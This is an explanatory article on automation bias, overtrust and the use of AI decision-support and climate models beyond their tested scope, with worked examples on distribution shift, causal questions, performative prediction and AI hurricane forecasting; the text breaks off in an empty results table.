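# Overtrust in AI decision support used beyond the model's scope

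## What automation bias, overtrust and a model's scope mean

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction, ranking or recommendation to a person, who makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to read scans, banks to score loan applicants, and planning offices to estimate flood risk. The person is there partly to catch the software's mistakes, but often misses them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples of the consequences this can have, from false legal accusations to deaths.

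The risk is greatest when someone uses a system on a problem it was neither built nor tested for. A tool that has earned a good reputation on one kind of problem can do much worse on another, with nothing on the screen to show the change. Climate policy has many such problems. A measure's effects may take decades to appear, those effects change the conditions for the next measure, and warming pushes the climate outside the range of past records.

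### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other evidence, including correct evidence that contradicts the advice. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

The research began in aircraft cockpits. In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist, according to the summary in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). Following the wrong advice was a commission error. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes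 a real case of an omission error, in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave the term its usual definition. They attributed both errors to using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their subjects were again pilots. Efforts to make the pilots accountable had no significant effect, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more.

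Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, then asked whether people would miss the same events without any automation. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes 80 students who flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The monitor stayed silent on six events, of which students with the monitor missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the monitor gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed 3.92 of the six, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges, unlike the monitor, were always right. Students with the monitor still did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

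### Attitude and behaviour

Overtrust is an attitude, the belief that a system is more reliable than it is for the task at hand. It differs from overreliance, which is the behaviour of accepting wrong advice. Researchers measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept.

Automation bias and overtrust can each occur without the other. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom had a low opinion of the software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Such a judge may accept a wrong prediction without overtrusting the software. Conversely, someone who overtrusts a tool may still check every output because the rules require it.

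The literature does not consistently distinguish overtrust from overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance strictly as an action, which includes delegating a task that one should have kept. Jovchevski and colleagues describe overtrust as a state that is psychological, attitudinal and behavioural at once. A paper that reports "overtrust" may therefore have measured only how often people accepted wrong advice, which would show overreliance but not what people believed.

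People can also underrely on advice, which means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers measure this as the share of right advice that people reject. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" of automation and underreliance "disuse", and they named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so either failure can start with designers or managers rather than the user.

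Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The four possibilities are:

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Each rate is calculated from one row only. The overreliance rate excludes all cases in which the system was right, and neither rate depends on how often the system is right.

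The table does not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Someone who had already reached the same wrong answer alone is still counted as overreliant. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 10 used this simple count. Another 10 looked at cases in which the person and the system disagreed at first, and measured whether people switched to right advice after starting out wrong and kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. That is a better test of judgement, but it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which many real tools do not ask them to do. Omission errors fit the table only if the system's silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

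### A shortcut or a mistaken belief

Jovchevski and colleagues compare two explanations of automation bias. The first is that people save mental effort by using the system's output instead of doing their own search. The second is that they are mistaken about how reliable the system is, because of its reputation or because it has worked well for them before.

The two accounts differ on how people handle contrary evidence. If people take a shortcut, those who make errors mostly haven't looked at the evidence, so errors should be more common when checking is laborious and drop off when the evidence is in plain view. If people overtrust the system, they may have looked at the evidence, and may even have worked out the right answer, but still defer because they trust the system more than the gauges or themselves. Showing them the evidence would then help little, and correcting their idea of the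 system's reliability would help more.

Skitka tested this by giving written scenarios to a total of 200 students. In one, a flight computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other engine is failing. The students read how reliable each source was (for example, 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges) and chose which engine to turn off. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. The average was −0.01 in a scenario about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear plant. When the computer and the gauges both indicated that action was needed, students mostly followed the more reliable source. When only one did, many leaned towards it even if it was less reliable, which suggests that a preference for action explains part of what looks like deference to machines.

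Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check. The scenarios are evidence against a liking for computers as such. They are weaker evidence against overtrust because they gave the reliability of each source in figures, which left people little room to misjudge it.

The simulated flights are more informative, and their results fit poorly with the overtrust account. The monitor gave notice of 94% of events, but the students guessed about 81%. On average they underestimated the monitor, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Within the group, though, students who thought the monitor made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt it relieved them of responsibility.

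Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others as evidence for the overtrust account. Players in a game of trust first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Of those who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when encouraged to by advice labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These players had seen the evidence against the AI's advice and interpreted it correctly, so a failure to look at the evidence cannot explain their choice.

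Both accounts are probably true, but of different situations. Skitka and her colleagues similarly concluded that beliefs about the computer strongly predicted compliance when the contrary information was easy to see, while attention and effort mattered more when it was hard to get. Jovchevski and colleagues call following advice without checking it "weak" automation bias, and following it despite having checked "strong" automation bias.

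They also answer a sceptic who holds that the strong kind is often not a bias, since a person unsure of their own answer does well to defer to a tool with a good record. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that a loan to an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is sound. The scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that people with such incomes are scarce in the system's data, but defers to it anyway because it has generally been accurate. The reply succeeds for this officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the tool on this applicant. Without that knowledge, deferring looks reasonable, even if the label turns out to be wrong.

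### A model's scope

The loan officer knew something about the system's scope. A model's scope is the set of questions, populations, conditions and uses for which there is evidence that the model is good enough. Suppose engineers have checked a flood model against forty years of storms in river towns and found that it ranks districts by risk well enough to decide where to send inspectors. That evidence covers only those towns, similar weather and that use. The model may also work well for a port city, in a climate three degrees warmer, or for pricing insurance on a single house, but nobody has shown that it does.

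A model's scope therefore depends on where tests have shown that it works well. An out-of-distribution case, meaning one unlike the model's training data, can still be within scope if the model has done well in tests on similar cases. Even a familiar case can be out of scope if the user asks a question that no test has covered.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and overtrust is trust in excess of that. Their requirement of specificity matters more here. It means that trust should match the capability of the particular function in use and change when the situation changes that capability. A planner may correctly judge how far to trust the flood model for river towns, then overtrust it by bringing the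 same level of trust to the port city, where the task is different. Lee and See also think trust should rest partly on whether people are using the automation as its designer intended, which users can judge only if somebody has told them what the designer intended.

When a model is used outside its scope, there is often no contrary evidence to consult. The pilots in 1992 had cockpit indicators that showed which engine was on fire, but a planner using an estimate of flooding in 2060 has no gauge readings from that year to check it against. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that automation bias requires contrary evidence which the person could have recognised. By that definition, a planner who follows a wrong estimate in good faith may not show automation bias, though the planner has still relied too much on the model and the flood wall is still too low.

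### The same habits on a harder problem

An invented example gives a baseline for judging how much damage a change of problem can do by itself. A user faces 100 yes-or-no decisions and would get 75 right alone. The AI gets 90 right. The user accepts 85 of the AI's 90 right answers and 7 of its 10 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, so the user gets 85 + 3 = 88 right with the AI's help. That is slightly worse than the AI alone and much better than the user alone.

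Now the user applies the same AI to problems outside its scope, where it is right in only 60 of 100 cases. The user would still get 75 right alone, and accepts right and wrong advice at the same rates as before.

| Out of 100 decisions | Familiar problem | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer is right | 90 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 85 | 56.7 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 3 | 12 |
| **Pair is right** | **88** | **68.7** |
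| User alone is right | 75 | 75 |

The user and the AI together now score about 69, and the user would have done better without the AI. The user's habits have not changed: the overreliance rate is 70% in both columns and the underreliance rate is about 6%. But the problem has changed, and the AI now gives 40 wrong answers instead of 10, so the same 70% overreliance rate leads to 28 mistakes instead of 7.

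In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, this pair is right in a share 0.944*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*). That equals the user's own 0.75 when *p* is just under 0.70. Accepting nearly everything raises the user's accuracy when *p* is above that point and lowers it when *p* is below. To get back to 75 on the new problem while accepting right advice as before, the user would have to reject about 18 of the 40 wrong answers instead of 12.

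Real users may not behave so consistently. They might grow wary on an unfamiliar problem and reject more of the wrong advice. Or the problem might be hard for them too, so that their own score falls from 75 as the AI's falls from 90, and they are less able to check the advice.

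## How a problem can fall outside a model's scope

In 2020 the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argued that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a purpose, rather than whether it is true or false in general. Almost every model is false as a full description because it simplifies its subject or leaves things out. A user needs to know whether using the model in a particular way and setting will very likely achieve the purpose. One of Parker's examples is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will pass a dangerous height within 48 hours. The model's adequacy depends on the forecasters and their methods as well as on its physics, and it also depends on the climate being like today's.

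A model can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. In *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), Parker describes how climate scientists excluded or gave less weight to some models in CMIP6, an international set of climate simulations, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. In *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026), Schmidt, Benson and colleagues apply the idea to emulators, fast machine-learning models trained to reproduce the output of slower physical simulations. An emulator that gives daily values may be accurate but too coarse for forecasting wind power. They warn that strong benchmark scores do not guarantee that an emulator will work in practice, and there is little evidence from practical use. Of 60 papers that cite an emulator called ACE2, they found only two that used it in a concrete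 application.

The surest way to judge whether a model is adequate for a task is to try it on that task. Climate planners often can't, because they compare several emissions paths and at most one will happen. They have to test the model on other cases and argue that those cases resemble the new one. The resemblance can fail if the inputs change, if the same inputs start to produce different outcomes, if the user asks about the effect of an action instead of asking for a forecast, or if a policy or the forecast itself changes the system being modeled.

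### New inputs

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a model receives while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, writes it as P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x) but P₁(y | x) = P₂(y | x). Here x is the inputs, y is the outcome, P(y | x) is the probability of y given x, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the old and new data.

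Suppose a model forecasts wheat yields from the average summer temperature, and all its data come from summers between 16 and 22°C. The model is a straight line that adds half a tonne per hectare for each degree. Suppose also that the real yield peaks at 24°C and falls on either side.

| Summer temperature | Real yield (tonnes per hectare) | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 16°C | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 18°C | 6.2 | 6.0 |
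| 20°C | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 22°C | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| **28°C** | **7.2** | **11.0** |

The forecast is wrong by at most a quarter of a tonne between 16 and 22°C, but by nearly four tonnes at 28°C. The error grows because the data did not reach the temperature at which yields begin to fall, not because wheat's response to heat has changed.

Engineers can sometimes correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the training cases that resemble the new ones. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes weighting each case by how common such cases are in the new setting, divided by how common they were in the old one. If the new setting contains cases that could never have occurred in the old one, this ratio is infinite and the method fails. For example, if the training data contains no summer above 22°C, reweighting cannot make it represent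 summers of 28°C.

Inputs can also shift without anyone noticing. Groh describes an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, closely following the original procedures. The accuracy of existing models dropped by 3% to 15%, and no obvious difference between the old and new images explained the drop.

### The same inputs, a different outcome

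Concept shift is the reverse case, in which the inputs look the same as before but their relation to the outcome has changed (P₁(y | x) ≠ P₂(y | x), while P₁(x) = P₂(x)). Suppose developers pave the fields upstream of a river town, and a storm that used to raise the river by one metre now raises it by a metre and a half. The rainfall inputs to the town's flood model still look normal, so comparing new inputs with old ones will not reveal the problem.

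When the correct answers change but the inputs look the same, only outcomes can reveal the change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same. For gradual changes, the textbook recommends further training on fresh data. That suits a model that predicts tomorrow's river level, because engineers can soon check the prediction against the river, but it does little for an estimate of flooding in 2060, which can't be checked until then.

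Groh notes that most real shifts change both the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes. Warming can do both by bringing heavier storms than any on record and by altering the soil that absorbs the rain. Groh treats covariate and concept shift as symptoms, and advises people to look for what has changed in the process that produces the data. Planners can act on that advice because they may well know about a change such as new paving, even though they can rarely estimate a probability distribution.

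### From forecasting to acting

A problem can also fall outside a model's scope when the world hasn't changed but the user asks a different kind of question. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know how likely rain is. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If people tend to dance just before the wet season, records of past dances would help the first person predict rain but mislead the policymaker about whether dancing causes it.

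The difference shows up in a short formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. The effect of changing the decision is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct value of the decision. It depends on the level of Y, so estimating it requires a forecast. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the decision's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance has no value except through any rain it brings, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and only the causal question remains.

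Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements for older Americans, which are worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to benefit. Their model predicts who will die within a year of surgery. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery may have caused some of them, so including them would have made the problem more than one of prediction. They estimate that giving the riskiest tenth of the operations to other eligible patients would prevent about 10,500 futile operations a year.

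Many climate decisions need both kinds of evidence. The value of a flood wall depends on future storms, which the wall can't affect, and on how much the wall reduces flooding when storms come. Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y in cases where they observe X, and P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y if someone intervenes to bring X about. An invented set of 200 towns shows how much these two probabilities can differ.

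| Towns | Number | Chance of a flood in ten years | Expected floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-lying, with a wall | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Low-lying, no wall | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| On high ground, with a wall | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| On high ground, no wall | 80 | 10% | 8 |

A wall halves the risk of flooding in both kinds of town. Yet 21 of the 100 towns with walls flood, compared with 18 of the 100 without, because most walls stand where floods are common. So P(flood | wall) is 21% and P(flood | no wall) is 18%. If a government built walls in all 200 towns, 30 would flood, and if it removed every wall, 60 would, so P(flood | do(wall)) is 15% and P(flood | do(no wall)) is 30%.

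A model trained on these towns could correctly treat a wall as a sign of danger, and an insurer could use it to set prices. A planner who used it to decide where to build would wrongly conclude that walls make floods more likely. An analyst can find the walls' true effect by comparing low-lying towns with each other, but only if the records include each town's height. Collecting more records without heights will not help.

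### Policies that change how people behave

Economists in the 1960s and 1970s fitted equations to past data, checked them against short-term forecasts, and then used them to compare policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that fitting past data and forecasting well in the short term did not justify using the equations to compare policies. In such a model, next year's economy is a function of this year's economy, the government's policy, random shocks and a set of fixed numbers, θ, which the economist estimates from the past. But θ summarises how people save, invest and set prices, and those choices depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations and so changes θ. This argument is now called the Lucas critique.

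A good forecasting record is no evidence that a model can compare policies. Forecasters of the time kept their record good partly by adjusting their equations to recent errors, which works well for predicting the next quarter but doesn't help predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried.

Lucas's clearest example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Existing estimates of its effect treated every change in the credit as permanent, although governments meant to switch it on and off to steady the economy. Firms have more reason to buy now if they expect the credit to end next year than if they expect it to last. Lucas calculated that, with interest at 14% and depreciation at 15%, a credit typically off for five years and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect. He thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because he had assumed that firms adjust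 fully within a year. A model of heat-pump subsidies could likewise underestimate the effect of a scheme with a closing date if its data came from permanent schemes.

Lucas's critique shows that an old relation can break under a new policy, but the size of the break varies and can be small. Lucas thought economists could still forecast the effects of a policy if the government follows a stable rule that people understand, because they can study how behaviour has varied with the rule. He saw no way to forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

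### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A prediction can influence the outcome it aims to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in their paper *Performative Prediction*. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe a prediction that undermines itself, in which a service that predicts light traffic on a road sends more drivers there. They trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who concluded in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible, and who contrasted social events with natural ones. Climate impacts are a mixture of the two, because a forecast has no effect on a heatwave but can affect how many people the heatwave kills.

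Suppose a heatwave would kill 100 people in a city that did nothing, and that the city prepares more thoroughly when the forecast is worse, so that deaths = 100 − 0.6 × forecast. A model trained on the years before any preparation forecasts 100 deaths. The city prepares, and 40 people die. Engineers retrain the model on that summer, and it forecasts 40. The city prepares less, and 76 people die. If the engineers retrain the model every year, the death toll goes to 54, 67 and 60, and eventually settles at 62.5, the only forecast that equals the number of deaths that follow it.

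At that point the model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best available model for the data its own use produces. In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, θ now stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on a case Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other θ gives a lower average ℓ(Z; θ) on cases drawn from D(θ*), so retraining returns the same model.

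Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. In the heatwave example, each extra death in the forecast prevents 0.6 real ones, a weak enough reaction for retraining to converge. If it prevented more than one, the forecasts would swing more widely each year.

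A stable forecast may not exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some published forecast will come true if the outcome responds continuously to forecasts. Many warning systems instead trigger action at a threshold. If the city acts only on forecasts of 60 deaths or more, those forecasts lead to 40 deaths and lower ones lead to 100, so no forecast can be right.

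A stable model can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data people collect while using one never contradict it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error. In the heatwave example, the stable forecast is perfectly accurate, but about 62 people die each year, and only 40 would if the city always prepared for 100. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes wanting a prediction to be accurate from wanting it to bring about a particular outcome. To save the most lives, the city needs to know how many people would die if it did nothing, P(deaths | do(nothing)), but retraining on each summer's deaths gradually replaces that figure with a different one.

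*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as a distribution shift that results from deploying the model. Engineers may not recognise it, because it can look like any other shift. The routine response is to retrain the model, and in this city the first retraining nearly doubled the number of deaths.

### A fuel tax

Several of these problems can affect a single decision. Suppose a government wants to know how much a permanent tax that raises fuel prices by 50% would reduce fuel use. Its model, trained on yearly price swings, estimates that a 10% price rise cuts use by 2%. Multiplying by five, the model forecasts that the tax would cut use by 10%.

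When fuel prices jump for a year, people skip some trips and keep their cars. When they expect prices to stay high, they can also replace the car, move closer to work or switch to electric. If this long-run response is three times as strong, the tax cuts fuel use by 30% rather than 10%. A government that needed a 25% cut and relied on the short-run estimate would have rejected a tax that was sufficient.

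The model's past accuracy would not reveal the error. It might have predicted fuel use to within one percentage point in each of the last thirty years, including years its makers held back for testing. But the price changes in those years were all temporary, so the test did not measure how well the model predicts fuel use after a permanent rise.

A 50% price rise may also be larger than any in the data, in which case even multiplying the effect of a 1% rise by 50 is a guess. If each further 1% rise removes 0.2% of the remaining use, the forecast cut in use is about 8% instead of 10%. With the stronger response, it is about 22% instead of 30%.

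Studies of fuel demand show the gap between observing a price and setting one. Fuel prices rise partly because people want more fuel, which hides how much a higher price discourages them. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a 2008 study estimated that a 10% price rise cuts fuel demand by 0.3% to 0.8% in the short run. A 2017 study by John Coglianese and others used differences in fuel taxes between US states to isolate price changes that drivers' demand did not cause, and estimated a cut of 3.7%.

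Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, studied Sweden, which introduced a carbon tax and a value-added tax on transport fuel in the early 1990s. Emissions from transport fell almost 11% below those of a comparison group built from similar countries. Demand for petrol responded three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to other price changes, so simulations that rely on ordinary price responses may greatly underestimate the effect of such a tax. Andersson told the American Economic Association that one reason is that drivers know a price rise may reverse next week but taxes rarely come down. His factor of three compares a tax with market prices, while the one in the invented example compares the long run with the short run, but both depend on people expecting the change to last.

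An analyst who tried to correct the model with published figures could still overestimate how much petrol demand responds to price. *Demand for gasoline is more price-inelastic than commonly thought* found that researchers rarely report estimates that are insignificant or have the wrong sign, and that this has doubled the average published response in both the short and long run. Sweden's result also has a limited scope, because the response in another country would depend on the level of its tax and the alternatives to petrol there.

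### What a forecast leaves undecided

Even a perfect forecast of every policy's effects would not be enough to choose between them. Suppose a fuel tax cuts fuel use by 30% and costs poor rural households 3% of their income, while a rail programme cuts fuel use by 15% and costs those households nothing. Which is better depends on how much weight the government gives to emissions and to those households, and data on fuel use cannot determine that. In the formula that Kleinberg and colleagues use, these judgements are part of the payoff function π, which they assume the policymaker already knows. That is roughly true for a hospital deciding on a knee operation, but much of the disagreement over climate policy is about π.

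A tool that ranks policies must contain some rule for how much each outcome is worth, whether or not its makers wrote it down. If it ranks policies by tonnes of carbon saved per euro, who pays has no effect on the ranking. A user who accepts the ranking accepts that value judgement as well as the forecast.

Values also affect what counts as adequate. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that such values have a proper place when models are judged by their purpose, because the purpose can include practical and ethical goals. A half-metre error in a flood forecast may be tolerable for deciding where to send inspectors but not for deciding whom to evacuate.

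### Models that come without a scope

A flood model is built to answer a particular question from a set list of inputs, and careful developers also record how they tested it. The scope of a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is harder to identify because users can type in any question. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report by 75 experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and describes its capabilities as "difficult to estimate reliably and define precisely". Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but they remain difficult to describe because they are general, and a model that can attempt more tasks is harder to describe.

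Developers publish test results for such models and prohibit some uses, but neither amounts to a declared scope. The tests sample a small part of what people ask, so a model that scores well on law exams and programming problems may still be unable to estimate the effect of a heat-pump subsidy in Poland. Users also cannot easily tell whether their question is out-of-distribution, because they have no practical way to search the vast training data.

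A language model may do well on some problems that no developer had in mind, because its broad training and ability to reason may carry over to them. In the fuel tax example, the specialised model cannot represent the difference between a passing price swing and a permanent tax. A language model's training text may have included the Lucas critique and estimates of long-run responses, and the model could apply them or check with the user whether the tax is meant to last. It might well give the better answer. If nobody has tested a model on a problem, there is no evidence of whether it does well or badly.

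A general model's reasoning may carry over to a new kind of problem, but this is a hypothesis that needs checking for each kind. The model can give a fluent answer whether or not its reasoning holds, so a user can't judge the reasoning by how well the answer reads. A fair test would ask about real policies whose results appeared only after the model's training ended, because otherwise a right answer might come from the training data. The testers would decide beforehand how large an error would be acceptable for the decision, and put the same questions to the specialised model. For a policy whose main effects are decades away, even this test would cover only the first few years.

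## Tests of climate models and chatbots beyond their proven range

Researchers can test a tool without involving users by comparing its output with what later happened, with a more detailed simulation, or with a standard for good advice. Such tests can show how often the tool is wrong and on which problems, but not whether decision-makers accept its wrong answers.

### Hurricane forecasts

AI has one of its best records in hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The most accurate comes from Google DeepMind, which trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. Both traditional and AI models start from current conditions. Traditional models then solve the equations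 of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, while AI models apply relationships learned from past weather, as the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) summarises a test on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. They were typically off by about 100 km in the storm's position and 11 knots (20 km/h) in wind speed.

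Live seasons are a harder test, because nobody knows the outcome when the model runs. Every six hours during a storm, the NHC forecasts the storm's position and wind speed at eight times between 12 hours and five days ahead. After the season, staff compare each forecast with the storm's reconstructed path. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average position error of the NHC's own Atlantic forecasts in 2025 as 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 (300 km) at five days. These forecasts beat almost every model, but DeepMind's was slightly more accurate from 12 to 72 hours ahead. At five days, DeepMind's average error was 165 nautical miles, against about 360 for the main US physics-based model, according to heise online's *AI beats meteorologists*.

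DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to 6 September its model predicted storm tracks better than the NHC, by as much as 30% at five days, and was about as accurate on wind speed. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. One storm is weak evidence, and Hogsett says that traditional models did better on some others.

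Even in this field, success at one task did not guarantee success at a closely related one. Forecasters measure skill against a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

Skill measures how much smaller a forecast's errors are than a baseline's. For storm tracks, the baseline uses only the storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved. The National Hurricane Center's skill at 48 hours in 2025 was 72%, so its errors were 28% as large as the baseline's. Negative skill means the baseline did better. In 2025 the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but Lowry reports that the European model's skill on storm strength was essentially negative, because it predicted storms that were far too weak. Anyone who trusted its wind speeds because its tracks were good would have overtrusted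 it.

The model with the lowest average error may be the wrong one to act on. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, but its early forecasts changed far more from one to the next than those of the National Hurricane Center (NHC). The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because a city can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

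### Next week and 2080

Weather is a favourable case for AI because forecasts can be checked so often. The 240 forecasts that the NHC issued for the Atlantic in 2025 contained up to 1,920 predictions of a storm's position, and each could be checked within five days. Frequent checks also lead to fixes. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that, when applied to the 2025 storms, cut its model's error on storm strength to a third of its previous level. So far the correction applies only to the version that produces a single forecast, and not to the sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer. Hurricane forecasts are also easier to judge than heatwave warnings, because a forecast doesn't change a hurricane's course, while a heatwave warning can lead people to take precautions that prevent the predicted harm.

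A climate projection for 2080 has none of these advantages except perhaps the last. It can be checked only once, more than fifty years from now, and only if the world follows the emissions path it assumes.

Even a flawless record on weekly forecasts would be weak evidence that a model can predict the climate of 2080. Next week's weather depends mainly on today's, while the climate of 2080 depends heavily on how much greenhouse gas people emit before then. The planet is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree Celsius per decade, or about 0.0005°C per week. A weather model that left out greenhouse gases would therefore lose almost no accuracy on next week's forecast, but it would miss all the warming by 2080.

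### How engineers train an emulator

For long-range questions, scientists use physical simulations that calculate how the air, oceans and land respond to emissions. These need so much computing that scientists can run them only a limited number of times. An emulator is a substitute that needs less computing. To make one, engineers typically run the physical simulation, save its inputs and outputs, and train a neural network to predict the outputs from the inputs. The training program goes through the data many times, adjusting the network to reduce its error. The engineers then test the network on data they held back from training.

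Some emulators predict climate directly from emissions, for example by using the month's carbon dioxide and soot to produce maps of temperature and rain. Others take the state of the atmosphere and predict its state a few hours later, then use that prediction as the next input. Hybrid systems keep most of the physical simulation and use a neural network only for processes too small for the simulation's grid, such as clouds.

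Emulators that work in steps have to keep small errors from accumulating. Suppose one makes the air 0.001°C too warm at each six-hour step and nothing corrects it. After five days the error is 0.02°C, too small to notice, but by 2080 it is about 79°C. According to *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), engineers have largely learned to keep long runs stable, but it is much less clear how accurate the emulators remain when the climate changes.

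Testers can already check a climate emulator's projections for 2080 by comparing them with physical simulations of that year. But this only tests whether the emulator matches the simulation. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an emulator that reproduces a simulation also reproduces its biases, so if the simulation is wrong about rainfall in 2080, an emulator that matches it perfectly will be just as wrong.

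### Trained on the past, tested on the future

*Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (Navarro, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tests three neural networks on "no-analog" climates, which emissions have pushed outside the range of the historical training data. Many emulators have simulated futures in their training data, which makes a test on those futures too easy, so the researchers trained the networks only on simulations of 1850 to 2014. Two of them, U-Net and ConvLSTM, are fairly simple designs that build up a map from local patterns. The third, ClimaX, is a larger "foundation model" that its developers had already trained on a broad collection of historical climate simulations.

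Each network turned monthly figures for carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot into maps of temperature and rain. The tests covered 2015 to 2023, and then two paths to 2100, SSP1-2.6 (deep emissions cuts) and SSP5-8.5 (very high emissions). For networks that emulated the physical model EC-Earth3, the table shows the change in error relative to the error on held-back data from 1850 to 2014.

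| Test | U-Net: temperature | U-Net: rain | ConvLSTM: temperature | ConvLSTM: rain | ClimaX: temperature | ClimaX: rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
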